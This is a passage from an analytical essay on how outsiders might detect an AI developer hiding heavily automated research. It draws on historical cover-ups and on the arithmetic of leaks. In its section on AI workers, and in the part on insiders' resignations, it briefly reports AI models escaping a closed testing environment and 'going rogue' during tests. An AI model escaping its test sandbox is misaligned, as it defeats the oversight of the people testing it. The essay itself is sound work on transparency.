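| Insiders needed | A few executives | A team or department | Most of the research staff |
| Counterparties needed | None | One or two, with confidentiality agreements | Several, or any that must publish the information themselves |
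| How long it must last | Weeks | Months | More than a year: a moderate rating becomes expensive |

A company has to deal with all of these difficulties together, so the highest rating in the first five rows decides how hard the sign is to suppress. If that rating is moderate and suppression has to last more than a year, it rises to hard. If all five ratings are easy, the sign stays easy to suppress for any length of time, because a company can keep quiet about some things indefinitely without real difficulty.

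Whether a sign is cheap to suppress depends on the size of the company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending roughly $19 billion a year on compute for developing models. Even if we count nothing else as research spending, suppressing a sign would still be cheap for the company at up to $190 million a year, or 1% of that spending.

"Insiders needed" means people who would have to keep quiet about something they might want to reveal, or lie themselves. Signing an ordinary confidentiality agreement isn't enough to make someone count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews among the ways that secret AI projects could be discovered. The risk of exposure grows with the number of insiders and with time. If 50 people know a secret and each independently has a 1% chance per year of revealing it,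 the chance that nobody reveals it is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, over one year and about 22% over three. The 1% is only an illustration, and real leaks aren't independent, since one resignation can encourage others.

Companies that do business with a developer have their own reasons to disclose information about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal hidden sites. A developer can tell its own staff what to say, but it has much less control over a listed supplier that wants to announce a large order to its shareholders.

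An observer can also use the scale to choose the masking rate in the likelihood calculation. As a starting point, companies with something to hide might mask a sign three times in four if masking is easy, half the time if it is moderately hard, and one time in ten if it is hard. With the other numbers from the example, the absence of the sign would lower a 10% estimate to 9.0%, 6.9% or 3.3%, respectively. These rates are assumptions, and a company with an unusually strong motive might mask more often.

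### Rating a large data centre

A sign needs separate ratings for masking and explaining away, as a large new data centre shows. Suppose a developer adds 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts their electricity use at about 130 megawatts. It also gives an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so this one would stand out.

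A developer would find it difficult to hide its power use. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* considers evaders who put their chips behind the electricity meter of a large factory or other industrial site, and counts only sites that use more than five times as much power as the hidden chips. Hiding 130 megawatts would therefore take a host that uses more than 650 megawatts. The evader could instead divide the chips among smaller hosts, but it would need at least five if each used about 150 megawatts, and every extra host is another party that has to keep the secret. If the evader generates its own power, an inspector could still look for evidence in the plant's energy balance instead of at the meter.

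*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly concludes that outsiders cannot rule out a hidden facility with the power of 100,000 H100s, but that one would be hard to conceal. Chip records leave room for much more hidden capacity. Of 20.2 million chips produced, the paper traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and it estimates that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those could fill ten such facilities, so production figures alone would not expose one.

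Hiding a data centre is therefore hard, mainly because other parties are involved. But these papers are about evaders who have to hide that the chips exist. An ordinary developer can build openly and easily explain the site away by saying it is for customers. Its landlord and power company don't need to know what the chips are doing, and a vague statement about growing demand carries little legal risk. A specific false claim in a securities filing would be riskier.

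Observers who find no large new site can be fairly confident that there isn't one, but if they do find one, they have much less reason to trust the company's account of what it is for.

### Working through a case

The order of work matters because people tend to adjust their standards to fit what they already believe. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how American leaders judged Soviet intentions under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. The evidence better supported her own theory, that leaders rely on their expectations and on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies favour the military hardware they are used to counting. It fitted poorly with the rival theory that observers concentrate on costly actions.

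People who study AI companies could easily make both mistakes. A journalist may give too much weight to a frank conversation with a founder, and a chip analyst may treat every new data centre as a sign of automated research. Someone who already distrusts a company may dismiss any reassuring evidence as public relations.

Observers can partly remedy this by writing down their starting estimate and the two probabilities for a sign before reading the company's explanation. They can then rate how hard the sign would be to mask and how hard it would be to explain away, and look for evidence of the ordinary cause from outside the company. The ratings need revising if circumstances change. For example, once a regulator announces that it is watching a sign, companies have a new reason to mask it or explain it away.

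Deciding in advance which signs to watch is also important. An innocent company that has a 10% chance of showing each of six independent signs has a 47% chance of showing at least one. An observer who searches for all six and reports only the one that turned up will make many innocent companies look suspicious. The observer should also count the five signs that did not appear, giving less weight to those the company could more easily have masked.

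An observer who sees several signs can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent under each hypothesis. Two independent signs with a ratio of 8 each would raise a 10% estimate to about 88%. But a shortage of chips could make a developer both cap usage and delay a model. If the shortage is real and explains both, the delay adds little to what the observer already knew from the cap. Two signs from unrelated parts of the business, such as a usage cap and a change in whom the company hires, are better evidence than two that one shortage could produce.

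## How long false explanations lasted in past cases

Outsiders can only guess how long an AI developer could keep up a false explanation, but past cases offer some guidance. A carmaker, an intelligence agency, the Soviet state and the wartime Allies all tried to hide something large, and the truth has since come out each time.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel car for the United States, where strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, would soon take effect. They realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy. According to a statement of facts that the company agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, they instead wrote software to cheat the emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. When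 the software detected the pattern, it turned the pollution controls fully on, then turned them down again when the car was on the road.

Volkswagen's trick worked for about five years, and the people who uncovered it weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly, according to Thiruvengadam (2019). It gave a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three diesel cars sold in America (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and another 5 to 20 times.

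Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and switched from masking the signs to explaining them away. Supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software. That October, employees told the California Air Resources Board (CARB), a state regulator, that driving patterns and technical issues had caused the results. CARB asked increasingly specific questions and ran more tests of its own, and regulators eventually threatened to block sales of the 2016 models. On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script for another evasive meeting. The next day an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted to using the software on September 3.

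The technical explanations lasted about 17 months, even though the regulators could repeat the measurement and stop the company from selling cars. Journalists and investors watching an AI developer have neither of these powers.

Volkswagen's first admission was also incomplete. In March 2015 its subsidiary Audi had assured CARB that its larger diesel engines did not have the problem, and CARB approved them for sale the next day. Those engines had cheating software too. Volkswagen publicly denied this on November 2, and Audi admitted it on November 19, eleven weeks after the first admission.

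The company had to keep working to hide the emissions. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving those cars in test mode on the road. The engineers had to explain the software to two senior supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used. The company then released an update that helped the software recognise tests, and told customers that the update improved their cars.

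Many people kept the secret. Engineers objected to the software in 2006 and again when Volkswagen extended it, but supervisors overruled them. IAV, an engineering firm half owned by Volkswagen, helped design it from November 2006, according to IAV's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. As the admission approached, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. If 40 people had each had an independent 1% chance per year of telling outsiders, the chance that all of them stayed silent for nine years would have been under 3%. At 0.2% per year, it would have been about 50%. These figures are rough because some of the 40 probably learned the secret late. Still, 1% looks too high for people who would have incriminated themselves by talking.

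A sign counts as hard to suppress on the cost-of-suppression scale if hiding it requires false statements to a regulator, yet Volkswagen made such statements for years. The figures in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* add up to about $20 billion in American penalties and settlements, or roughly $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars. Assuming, as a guess, that cheating earned the company $5,000 a car, it was worthwhile only if the risk of exposure was below about 13%. The managers may have thought the risk was lower than that or expected a much smaller penalty.

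By 2014, however, the company was already liable for the cars it had sold, so confessing meant paying at once, while lying again gave it some chance of never paying. The threat of a penalty may therefore deter a company from making a first false statement but encourage it to make another once it is liable.

### The Hughes Glomar Explorer

The CIA wanted to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from more than three miles down in the Pacific. It couldn't hide a ship big enough for the job, so it used the cover story that the ship would mine manganese from the seabed. In November 1970 the industrialist Howard Hughes agreed to act as the owner of the ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer.

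The cover story survived close inspection. In the summer of 1974, two Soviet naval vessels watched the ship almost continuously for nearly 14 days, according to *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010), a summary of the CIA's declassified history. *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print* (Robarge, 2012) adds that one came within 200 yards. The Soviets had also received an anonymous tip about the operation, but apparently did nothing because they thought it was technically impossible. Their disbelief may have protected the secret as much as the cover story did.

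Hughes was a good front man because his companies were private, so they did not have to explain the project to shareholders or a securities regulator, as a listed AI developer would. He also had a reputation for exotic projects. The oceanographer Jacques Cousteau, quoted in Time's *The Great Submarine Snatch*, had always found the mining scheme implausible but took it seriously because he believed Hughes avoided uneconomic ventures.

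Thousands of people in a dozen government departments and private companies worked on the project, and most did not need to know its purpose. Time reports that the 40 mining staff among the ship's crew of 170 knew the mission and that the others probably did not. Some contractors had doubts because the specifications, such as those for the giant grappling hooks, were so odd for a mining ship.

The cover story also led the CIA to let more people into the secret. John Hollett, an engineer on the mining side, had to find clients for the mining technology, so he reasonably tried the US Navy. University of Michigan Engineering (2020) recounts that his boss reprimanded him and the CIA then had to vet him and tell him the truth. A large cover operation needs employees who believe the cover story, and a diligent employee may stumble on the real purpose.

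The secret came out by accident after burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles on June 5, 1974, and a memo connecting Howard Hughes to the CIA went missing. The agency asked the FBI for help, the FBI brought in the local police, and by autumn reporters were hearing rumours, according to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*. The CIA's director persuaded journalists to hold the story temporarily, but the Los Angeles Times published a partial account in February 1975, and the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the rest on March 18. The cover story had lasted a little over four years.

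Robarge notes that the memo had apparently never left the building. A security guard found it and later destroyed it. If the memo was never stolen, the CIA exposed its own secret by searching for it.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax near a military site that produced the bacteria. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* traces the outbreak to an exhaust vent at the site, where staff had removed a clogged filter without replacing it and the machines then ran for several hours. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105.

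The meat explanation was plausible because people do catch anthrax from infected animals, but it fitted the details badly. Natural anthrax is nearly always a skin infection, and victims in Sverdlovsk had breathed the bacteria in. During a natural epidemic in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, people widely ate contaminated meat, yet about 95% of the cases that doctors saw were uncomplicated skin infections, according to *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic*. Sverdlovsk had a vastly higher rate of lung infections.

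Outsiders could not easily make this comparison at the time. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. American officials suspected an accident by 1980 but could not prove one, so the meat story remained the official account for 13 years, though it was not widely believed abroad. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

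Independent proof came in 1994, when Matthew Meselson and colleagues published *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* in *Science*. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching south from the military weapons plant. Livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not have caused cases in a line downwind of the plant.

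The Soviet state's explanation accounted for an outbreak, but it did not fit where the victims had lived and worked or which way the wind had blown. The state could not change those facts by destroying hospital files. A developer's claim of a chip shortage could fail in the same way if, for example, the new limits fell mainly on products that use few chips.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium atoms split without being hit by a neutron. Two years later, while serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He had no explanation for their disappearance to check. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working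 on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a Soviet bomb.

Flyorov was right. American and British physicists had been withholding their results for fear of helping Germany. An American journal had printed his discovery in 1940, so the silence had lasted at most two years when he drew his conclusion from it. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books says that his paper had received no published response, which was odd for such an important result.

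The war was an obvious alternative explanation, since it had drawn physicists away from their normal research. That would explain a general drop in papers, but not why one of the most exciting subjects in physics disappeared from journals that were still coming out. When an AI developer publishes less, an observer can similarly check whether the number of papers on automated research has fallen faster than the number on everything else.

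To avoid a noticeable gap in published research on fission, the physicists would have had to keep publishing useful results, which was what they were trying to prevent. They could perhaps have explained the gap publicly, but that would have drawn attention to it.

Flyorov's inference was less decisive than popular accounts suggest. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had learned of massive British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to the Wilson Center, both intelligence reports and Soviet scientists prodded Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Flyorov could infer from missing papers that a secret project existed, but the Soviet government needed spies to learn how large it was and how close it was to a bomb.

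### Purpose, existence and exposure

| Case | Hidden fact | Explanation offered | People and outside parties | How long it held | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Software that cheated emissions tests | Driving patterns and technical issues | Dozens of staff and an engineering firm | About 5 years unnoticed, then 17 months of explanations | Road tests, then an employee |
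| Glomar Explorer | Recovery of a Soviet submarine | Deep-sea mining | Thousands of people in a dozen departments and companies | Just over 4 years | A burglary and the search that followed |
| Sverdlovsk | A leak from a military anthrax plant | Contaminated meat | No reliable count; the army, secret police and hospitals | 13 years as the official account | An official admission, then a map of the victims |
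| Allied bomb research | A programme to build a nuclear weapon | None | Physicists and journals in at least two countries | 2 years at most | Spies and missing papers |

Large, physical evidence was harder to hide than the reason for it. The CIA could not hide the ship and the Soviet authorities could not hide dozens of deaths, but both concealed the reason for years. Volkswagen is an exception. It hid its software for about five years, but once somebody had measured the resulting pollution, the company could explain the pollution away for less than a year and a half. Software is easier to hide because it takes up no space and outsiders can detect it only through its effects.

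Research automation resembles both the Glomar Explorer and Volkswagen cases. Outsiders can see a developer's data centres, as they could see the ship, but its AI agents are as hard to observe as Volkswagen's code. Nobody has yet found a way to measure research automation that is as cheap and clear as testing a car's emissions on the road.

Independent measurements began to expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating and refuted the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk. In both cases, investigators checked something that the people hiding the truth had not prepared for. Volkswagen, for example, had set up its cars to pass laboratory tests, so investigators found the excess emissions by testing on the road. This supports Jervis's warning about evidence that everyone knows is being watched. Regulators who routinely ask a developer for the same figure should sometimes check a different one.

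Insiders helped less than we might expect, given how many people knew. The Volkswagen employee spoke up more than a year after the road tests, when regulators were already close to the answer. Yeltsin spoke up after the Soviet Union, which had told the lie, no longer existed. Soviet informants revealed the Allied bomb programme early, but they told a foreign government and the public learned nothing. Secrets as big as the Glomar Explorer may be exposed by accident fairly often, because so many offices hold a piece of them, but an observer cannot rely on accidents such as a burglary.

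### The secrets that nobody found

These four cases are a biased sample, because a secret has to come out before anyone can study it. Suppose there are 100 false explanations, each with a 10% chance of exposure every year. After ten years, outsiders will have discovered about 65 of them, and those 65 will have lasted less than five years on average. The average for all 100 is ten years. Someone who studied only the known cases would think false explanations are exposed about twice as fast as they really are. If some secrets have almost no chance of coming out, the error is even larger.

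Choosing well-known cases biases the sample in the other direction. A company that tells a clumsy lie and withdraws it within a week is rarely remembered, so well-known cases tend to involve many people and false explanations that lasted for years. It is hard to say which bias is stronger, and four cases from such different settings couldn't support a reliable average anyway.

Parts of a secret may stay hidden after the rest is exposed. Bennett (2024), in *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release*, notes that the CIA acknowledged having about 128,000 records on the project and that the vast majority remain closed. In 1981 an American appeals court wondered whether the ship had served "some still-secret third function". The court also recognised that the CIA might just want to hide that it had nothing left to hide. When a developer refuses to comment on its internal models, outsiders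 likewise can't tell whether it is hiding anything.

A good test can reveal some of the missing cases. After the Volkswagen scandal, American and European authorities investigated other carmakers and found "widespread misconduct across the industry", according to the ICCT. In 2013, a list of known cheats could not have included those companies. Investigators discovered the misconduct because they had a reason to look and a method that worked.

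The sample also leaves out companies whose innocent explanations were true. Honest carmakers cite driving patterns and technical issues to regulators too, so Volkswagen's lies don't show how often such explanations are false. To estimate that for AI developers, an observer would have to record explanations as companies gave them, such as every reason offered over a year for new usage limits, and then check them all, including those that sounded reasonable.

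## Secrecy inside the company: staff, leaks and unpublished research

Volkswagen kept its emissions software secret for years although dozens of people knew about it. An AI developer that wanted to hide how far it had automated its research would also depend on its staff keeping quiet. It already has several ways to ensure this, mostly to protect its models and methods from theft.

### Code names, restricted teams and exit agreements

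OpenAI gave the project behind its o1 model the code name Strawberry. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that, under a policy of "information tenting", staff could discuss the work in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to the project. Restricting a team in this way reduces the number of people who could describe the whole project to an outsider. It also prevents researchers elsewhere in the company from catching the team's mistakes or building on its results, so a developer that restricted most of its research this way would probably slow itself down.

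In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the promise, except where it was mutual. Until Vox's report, outsiders who were reassured by former employees' silence did not know that some of those employees stood to lose a lot of money by speaking.

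Ordinary confidentiality agreements remained in place. A few weeks later, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that such agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing the company of recklessness without offering many details. The lack of detail does weaken the letter as evidence, but people bound to confidentiality can hardly supply more. An observer can't tell from a vague warning whether the writer is withholding specifics or has none.

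### Why a developer publishes fewer papers

Developers have also become more careful about what they publish. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

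A developer that publishes less research can attribute the drop to competition or security. This explanation rates as easy in every row of the cost-of-suppression scale. It costs no money and few sales, a vague statement breaks no rule, and no counterparty has to cooperate. Even the researchers whose papers the company holds back may believe the explanation, so only a few executives would need to know of any other motive.

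The explanation is also often true. No AI agent could do much research in early 2023, so OpenAI must have withheld GPT-4's details for other reasons. Suppose, as a guess, that a developer has a 90% chance of publishing less if it is hiding heavy automation, and a 70% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so a fall in publication would raise a 10% estimate that the developer is hiding heavy automation only to 12.5%. Continued publication of its best methods would be stronger evidence, lowering the estimate to about 3.6%. However, observers would have to judge how useful the papers were, because a company could publish as many as before by including minor results.

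A company may also withhold research to protect its reputation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AI. He told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Papers on risk could therefore stop appearing for a different reason from papers on training methods.

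Automation can strengthen a developer's competitive reasons for withholding research, because publishing a method hurts the developer more if a rival's agents can use it immediately. The company could therefore truthfully cite competition without revealing that it is automating its research.

More specific explanations are easier to check. If a developer blames a six-month embargo, its papers should come out about six months late. If after two years it has published other papers but none on automated research, the embargo doesn't explain the gap. An observer can also look for researchers who still work at the company but no longer publish regularly, as they once did. Finding several in one specialty would be stronger evidence of secrecy than a fall in the company's total number of papers, as with the missing papers on fission.

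### The arithmetic of leaks

If each of *N* insiders has an independent probability *p* of revealing a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*Nt*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, the chance of a leak within a year is about 5% for 5 insiders, 39% for 50 and over 99.9% for 1,000.

The best-known attempt to estimate *p* produced a figure far below 1%. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked whether thousands of people could have hidden a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. He took three real secrets that had come out, assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least 50% by the time of exposure, and solved for the lowest value of *p* that fitted each case.

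The lowest of the three, about 4.09 in a million per year, came from PRISM, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gave 4.20 in a million. A scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI gave 245 in a million, 60 times the lowest figure.

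Grimes used the lowest figure because he wanted to be generous to the conspirators. If a moon-landing hoax would have collapsed even with exceptionally discreet staff, it would also have collapsed with ordinary staff. There is no reason to use the lowest figure when estimating how likely an AI developer is to leak. The Volkswagen case pointed to a rate of around 0.2%.

| Insiders | Lowest estimate by Grimes (0.0004%) | Highest estimate by Grimes (0.0245%) | Volkswagen, roughly (0.2%) | Illustration (1%) |
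|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 22% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

The percentages in the body of the table are the chances of at least one leak within a year. For 1,000 insiders, they range from well under 1% to near certainty, so the choice of *p* matters at least as much as the number of people. Anyone who argues that "somebody would have talked" assumes something about *p*, usually without giving a number.

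### Objections to the estimate

Critics found a mathematical error in Grimes's paper within days. His curves for secrets whose keepers gradually die showed the chance of exposure rising for some decades and then falling. But the chance that a secret has come out by a certain date can't fall as the date gets later. A commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared the result to a medical study in which "dead patients spring back into life". Grimes published new equations that March. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, notes that his main conclusions did not change because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

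Even with a constant number of insiders, his formula differs from the one above. He writes the chance of exposure as 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>)</sup>. The inner term, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, is the chance of at least one leak in a year, but he uses it as the average number of leaks per year. The two are nearly equal when leaks are rare. When leaks are common, the average can be 5 or 10, but the inner term can't exceed 1, so his formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know. For 1,000 insiders with a 1% annual leak rate, it gives 63% instead of more than 99.9%. He kept the same term when he restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. For an AI developer with a few dozen insiders and a low leak rate, the difference is small enough to ignore.

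The data are a bigger problem than the formula. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could extract a general value of *p* from three cases when one gave an estimate more than 50 times the others. Three estimates are better than none, as the paper's editor replied, but that doesn't make any of them suitable for a technology company.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the most thorough criticism of Grimes's estimate. He points out that Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which would make *p* too high. Grimes also counted whole institutions as insiders, which would make *p* too low. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. If only 300 of them knew enough to expose the programme, the same calculation would give a *p* of about 0.04%, a hundred times his figure. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks the second outweighs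 the first. He may be right, but we can't check without knowing how many secrets never came out.

Hagen also cites the philosopher M R. X. Dentith's observation that none of the three whistleblowers had been a conspirator. Each worked at or with the institution and came across something wrong. For an AI developer, *N* should therefore include people outside the restricted team who are well placed to notice what the team is doing.

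A leak may not end a secret, either. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI scandal, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions that journalists and experts never accepted. He also cites David Coady's argument that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. This applies strongly to automated research, because a developer might need to hide a sudden acceleration for only a few months.

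### Workers that cannot resign

Some people who worry about secret intelligence explosions argue that automation would make secrets easier to keep. They compare AI workers with human researchers on a dictatorship's military project. The dictatorship can confine its researchers, listen to their conversations and interrogate them regularly, but this is expensive and makes them less productive. A company already controls where its AI workers run, and it can record everything they write, question them as often as it likes and erase their memories. AI workers also have no careers to protect, no friends to confide in and no right to resign. A small group of scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers and would be the only people able to leak.

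Reducing the number of insiders by a factor of 20 can make a leak unlikely instead of likely. If each human researcher has a 0.2% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak over six months is 63% with 1,000 researchers, about 5% with 50, and 0.5% with 5.

But an AI workforce would not keep secrets perfectly. Copies of one model behave alike, so a thousand copies are closer to one insider who may face the same temptation a thousand times than to a thousand independent insiders. If the model is disposed to tell outsiders about wrongdoing, or to reach outside systems while pursuing a task, many copies may do so at once. The second possibility is plausible, since Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment. Such an escape can draw attention to an unreleased model even if nobody intended to reveal it.

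The few remaining humans might also be more likely to talk. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to supervise advanced AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If he is right, a company that shared a secret only with its senior researchers would be trusting the people who worried most. But they would also tend to own the most shares, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. It is hard to say whether their worry or their shares would influence them more.

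### How many people would notice

In 2026, automation had spread through ordinary research teams at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so everyone in those teams could see at least some of it. The argument's assumption that only the scientists directing the agents would know about the acceleration was therefore far from true.

Staff outside research would notice other signs, even without understanding the research. Those who allocate chips would see internal inference growing, and those who manage computing costs would see the bill. The product team might wonder why a finished model had no release date. Most of these people would see too little to be sure what was happening, but a journalist who spoke to three of them could learn much more than any one of them knew.

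Outsiders can also learn about a developer's use of AI through informal conversation. Toner and colleagues write that private conversations, including some at their workshop, confirmed that developers' heavy use of AI was real and not just marketing. One successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. His remark was not a leak, but it gave outsiders at a closed meeting a decent idea of what was going on. To hide a sudden acceleration, a developer would have to stop hundreds of people from making remarks like this to friends at other companies.

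A developer could limit the secret to a few insiders by moving or dismissing most of its current researchers. That would be visible, although the company could give ordinary reasons for job cuts. It could instead keep the researchers and tell them less, but they would probably notice losing access to the best models or to most of the computing capacity.

Automation could also leave each insider understanding less. Toner and colleagues expect heavily automated research to produce fewer results that humans can read and to leave less time to review them. An employee might then know that progress had become much faster without knowing why, or what the newest model could do. They could still raise the alarm, but would have trouble answering a sceptical reporter's questions.

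At the end of 2026, the argument that an AI workforce leaks less therefore does not describe any leading developer well, but it is a reason for concern about the future. It would become much stronger if a company's research came to depend on a few dozen people. Outsiders can watch for this by tracking how many researchers a company employs and how many still appear to work on its main models.

### What insiders revealed in 2025 and 2026

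Some people at AI developers seem willing to speak out. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a long compilation of concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. It drew on legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports, according to Fortune (2025). The following year, staff at the leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune counted the next major episode, in September 2026, as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023.

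That episode was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Coxon wrote on September 8 that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He added that executives and senior researchers softened their language in the press but expressed fear in private.

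Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, distinguishes what the researcher alleged from what people assumed he had alleged. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone, and he described researchers who saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

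Outsiders learned from this that a well-placed researcher and some of his colleagues were frightened, but not how much of Anthropic's pretraining research AI was doing or how far the company's best internal model was ahead of Claude's public version. Coxon's complaint in September contained fewer new figures on automation than Anthropic had published in June. A Fortune reporter criticized his post as one more that left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next".

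David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in early October. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI developers to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. His main example, OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, was already public. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

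Robinson led transparency work, so he presumably knew a good deal about what OpenAI chose not to publish. If the company had been hiding an enormous acceleration, we might expect him to hint at it, and his criticism of haste and carelessness isn't much of a hint. But confidentiality obligations may have prevented him from saying more, and he may not have had access to the relevant research. His essay is therefore at most weak evidence that OpenAI had nothing dramatic to reveal.

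The only reported transfer of confidential material in these weeks involved other people. On October 1, OpenAI said it had parted with three researchers, whom it accused of "breaking the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Sinkewicz (2026), relying on a Wall Street Journal report, writes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that the three worked on safety and had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety organisation.

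If the allegation is true, staff at a leading developer do sometimes pass information to outsiders. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, three in a year would be a rate of 0.06%, which is between Grimes's highest figure and the one from Volkswagen. The true rate could be higher because a company doesn't catch everyone, and because most employees have no important secrets to pass on. The dismissals may also discourage others from leaking. The public learned that the researchers had lost their jobs but not what they had shared, so most outsiders can learn nothing from a leak even when one occurs.

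A year without a leak that the public believes is less reassuring when fewer people know the secret. Suppose that 1,000 people know their company is hiding heavy automation, that each has a 0.2% chance per year of leaking it, and that the public hears and believes only one leak in three. There is then about a 51% chance that a year passes without a believed leak. If honest companies never have such leaks, a year without one lowers a 10% estimate that the company is hiding heavy automation to about 5.4%. With only 50 insiders, the chance of such a year is 97%, and the estimate falls only to 9.7%.

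### When to believe an insider

Insiders can be sincere but wrong about their company's progress. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement. More than three years later, OpenAI was announcing an AI research intern, which falls short of that prediction.

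Coxon's sincerity is hard to doubt. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. In Spence's terms, leaving early was a costly signal, since a person who only wanted publicity for a valuable employer would have been better off waiting. But a sincere person can still be mistaken, and the 2023 engineer might have given up the same money.

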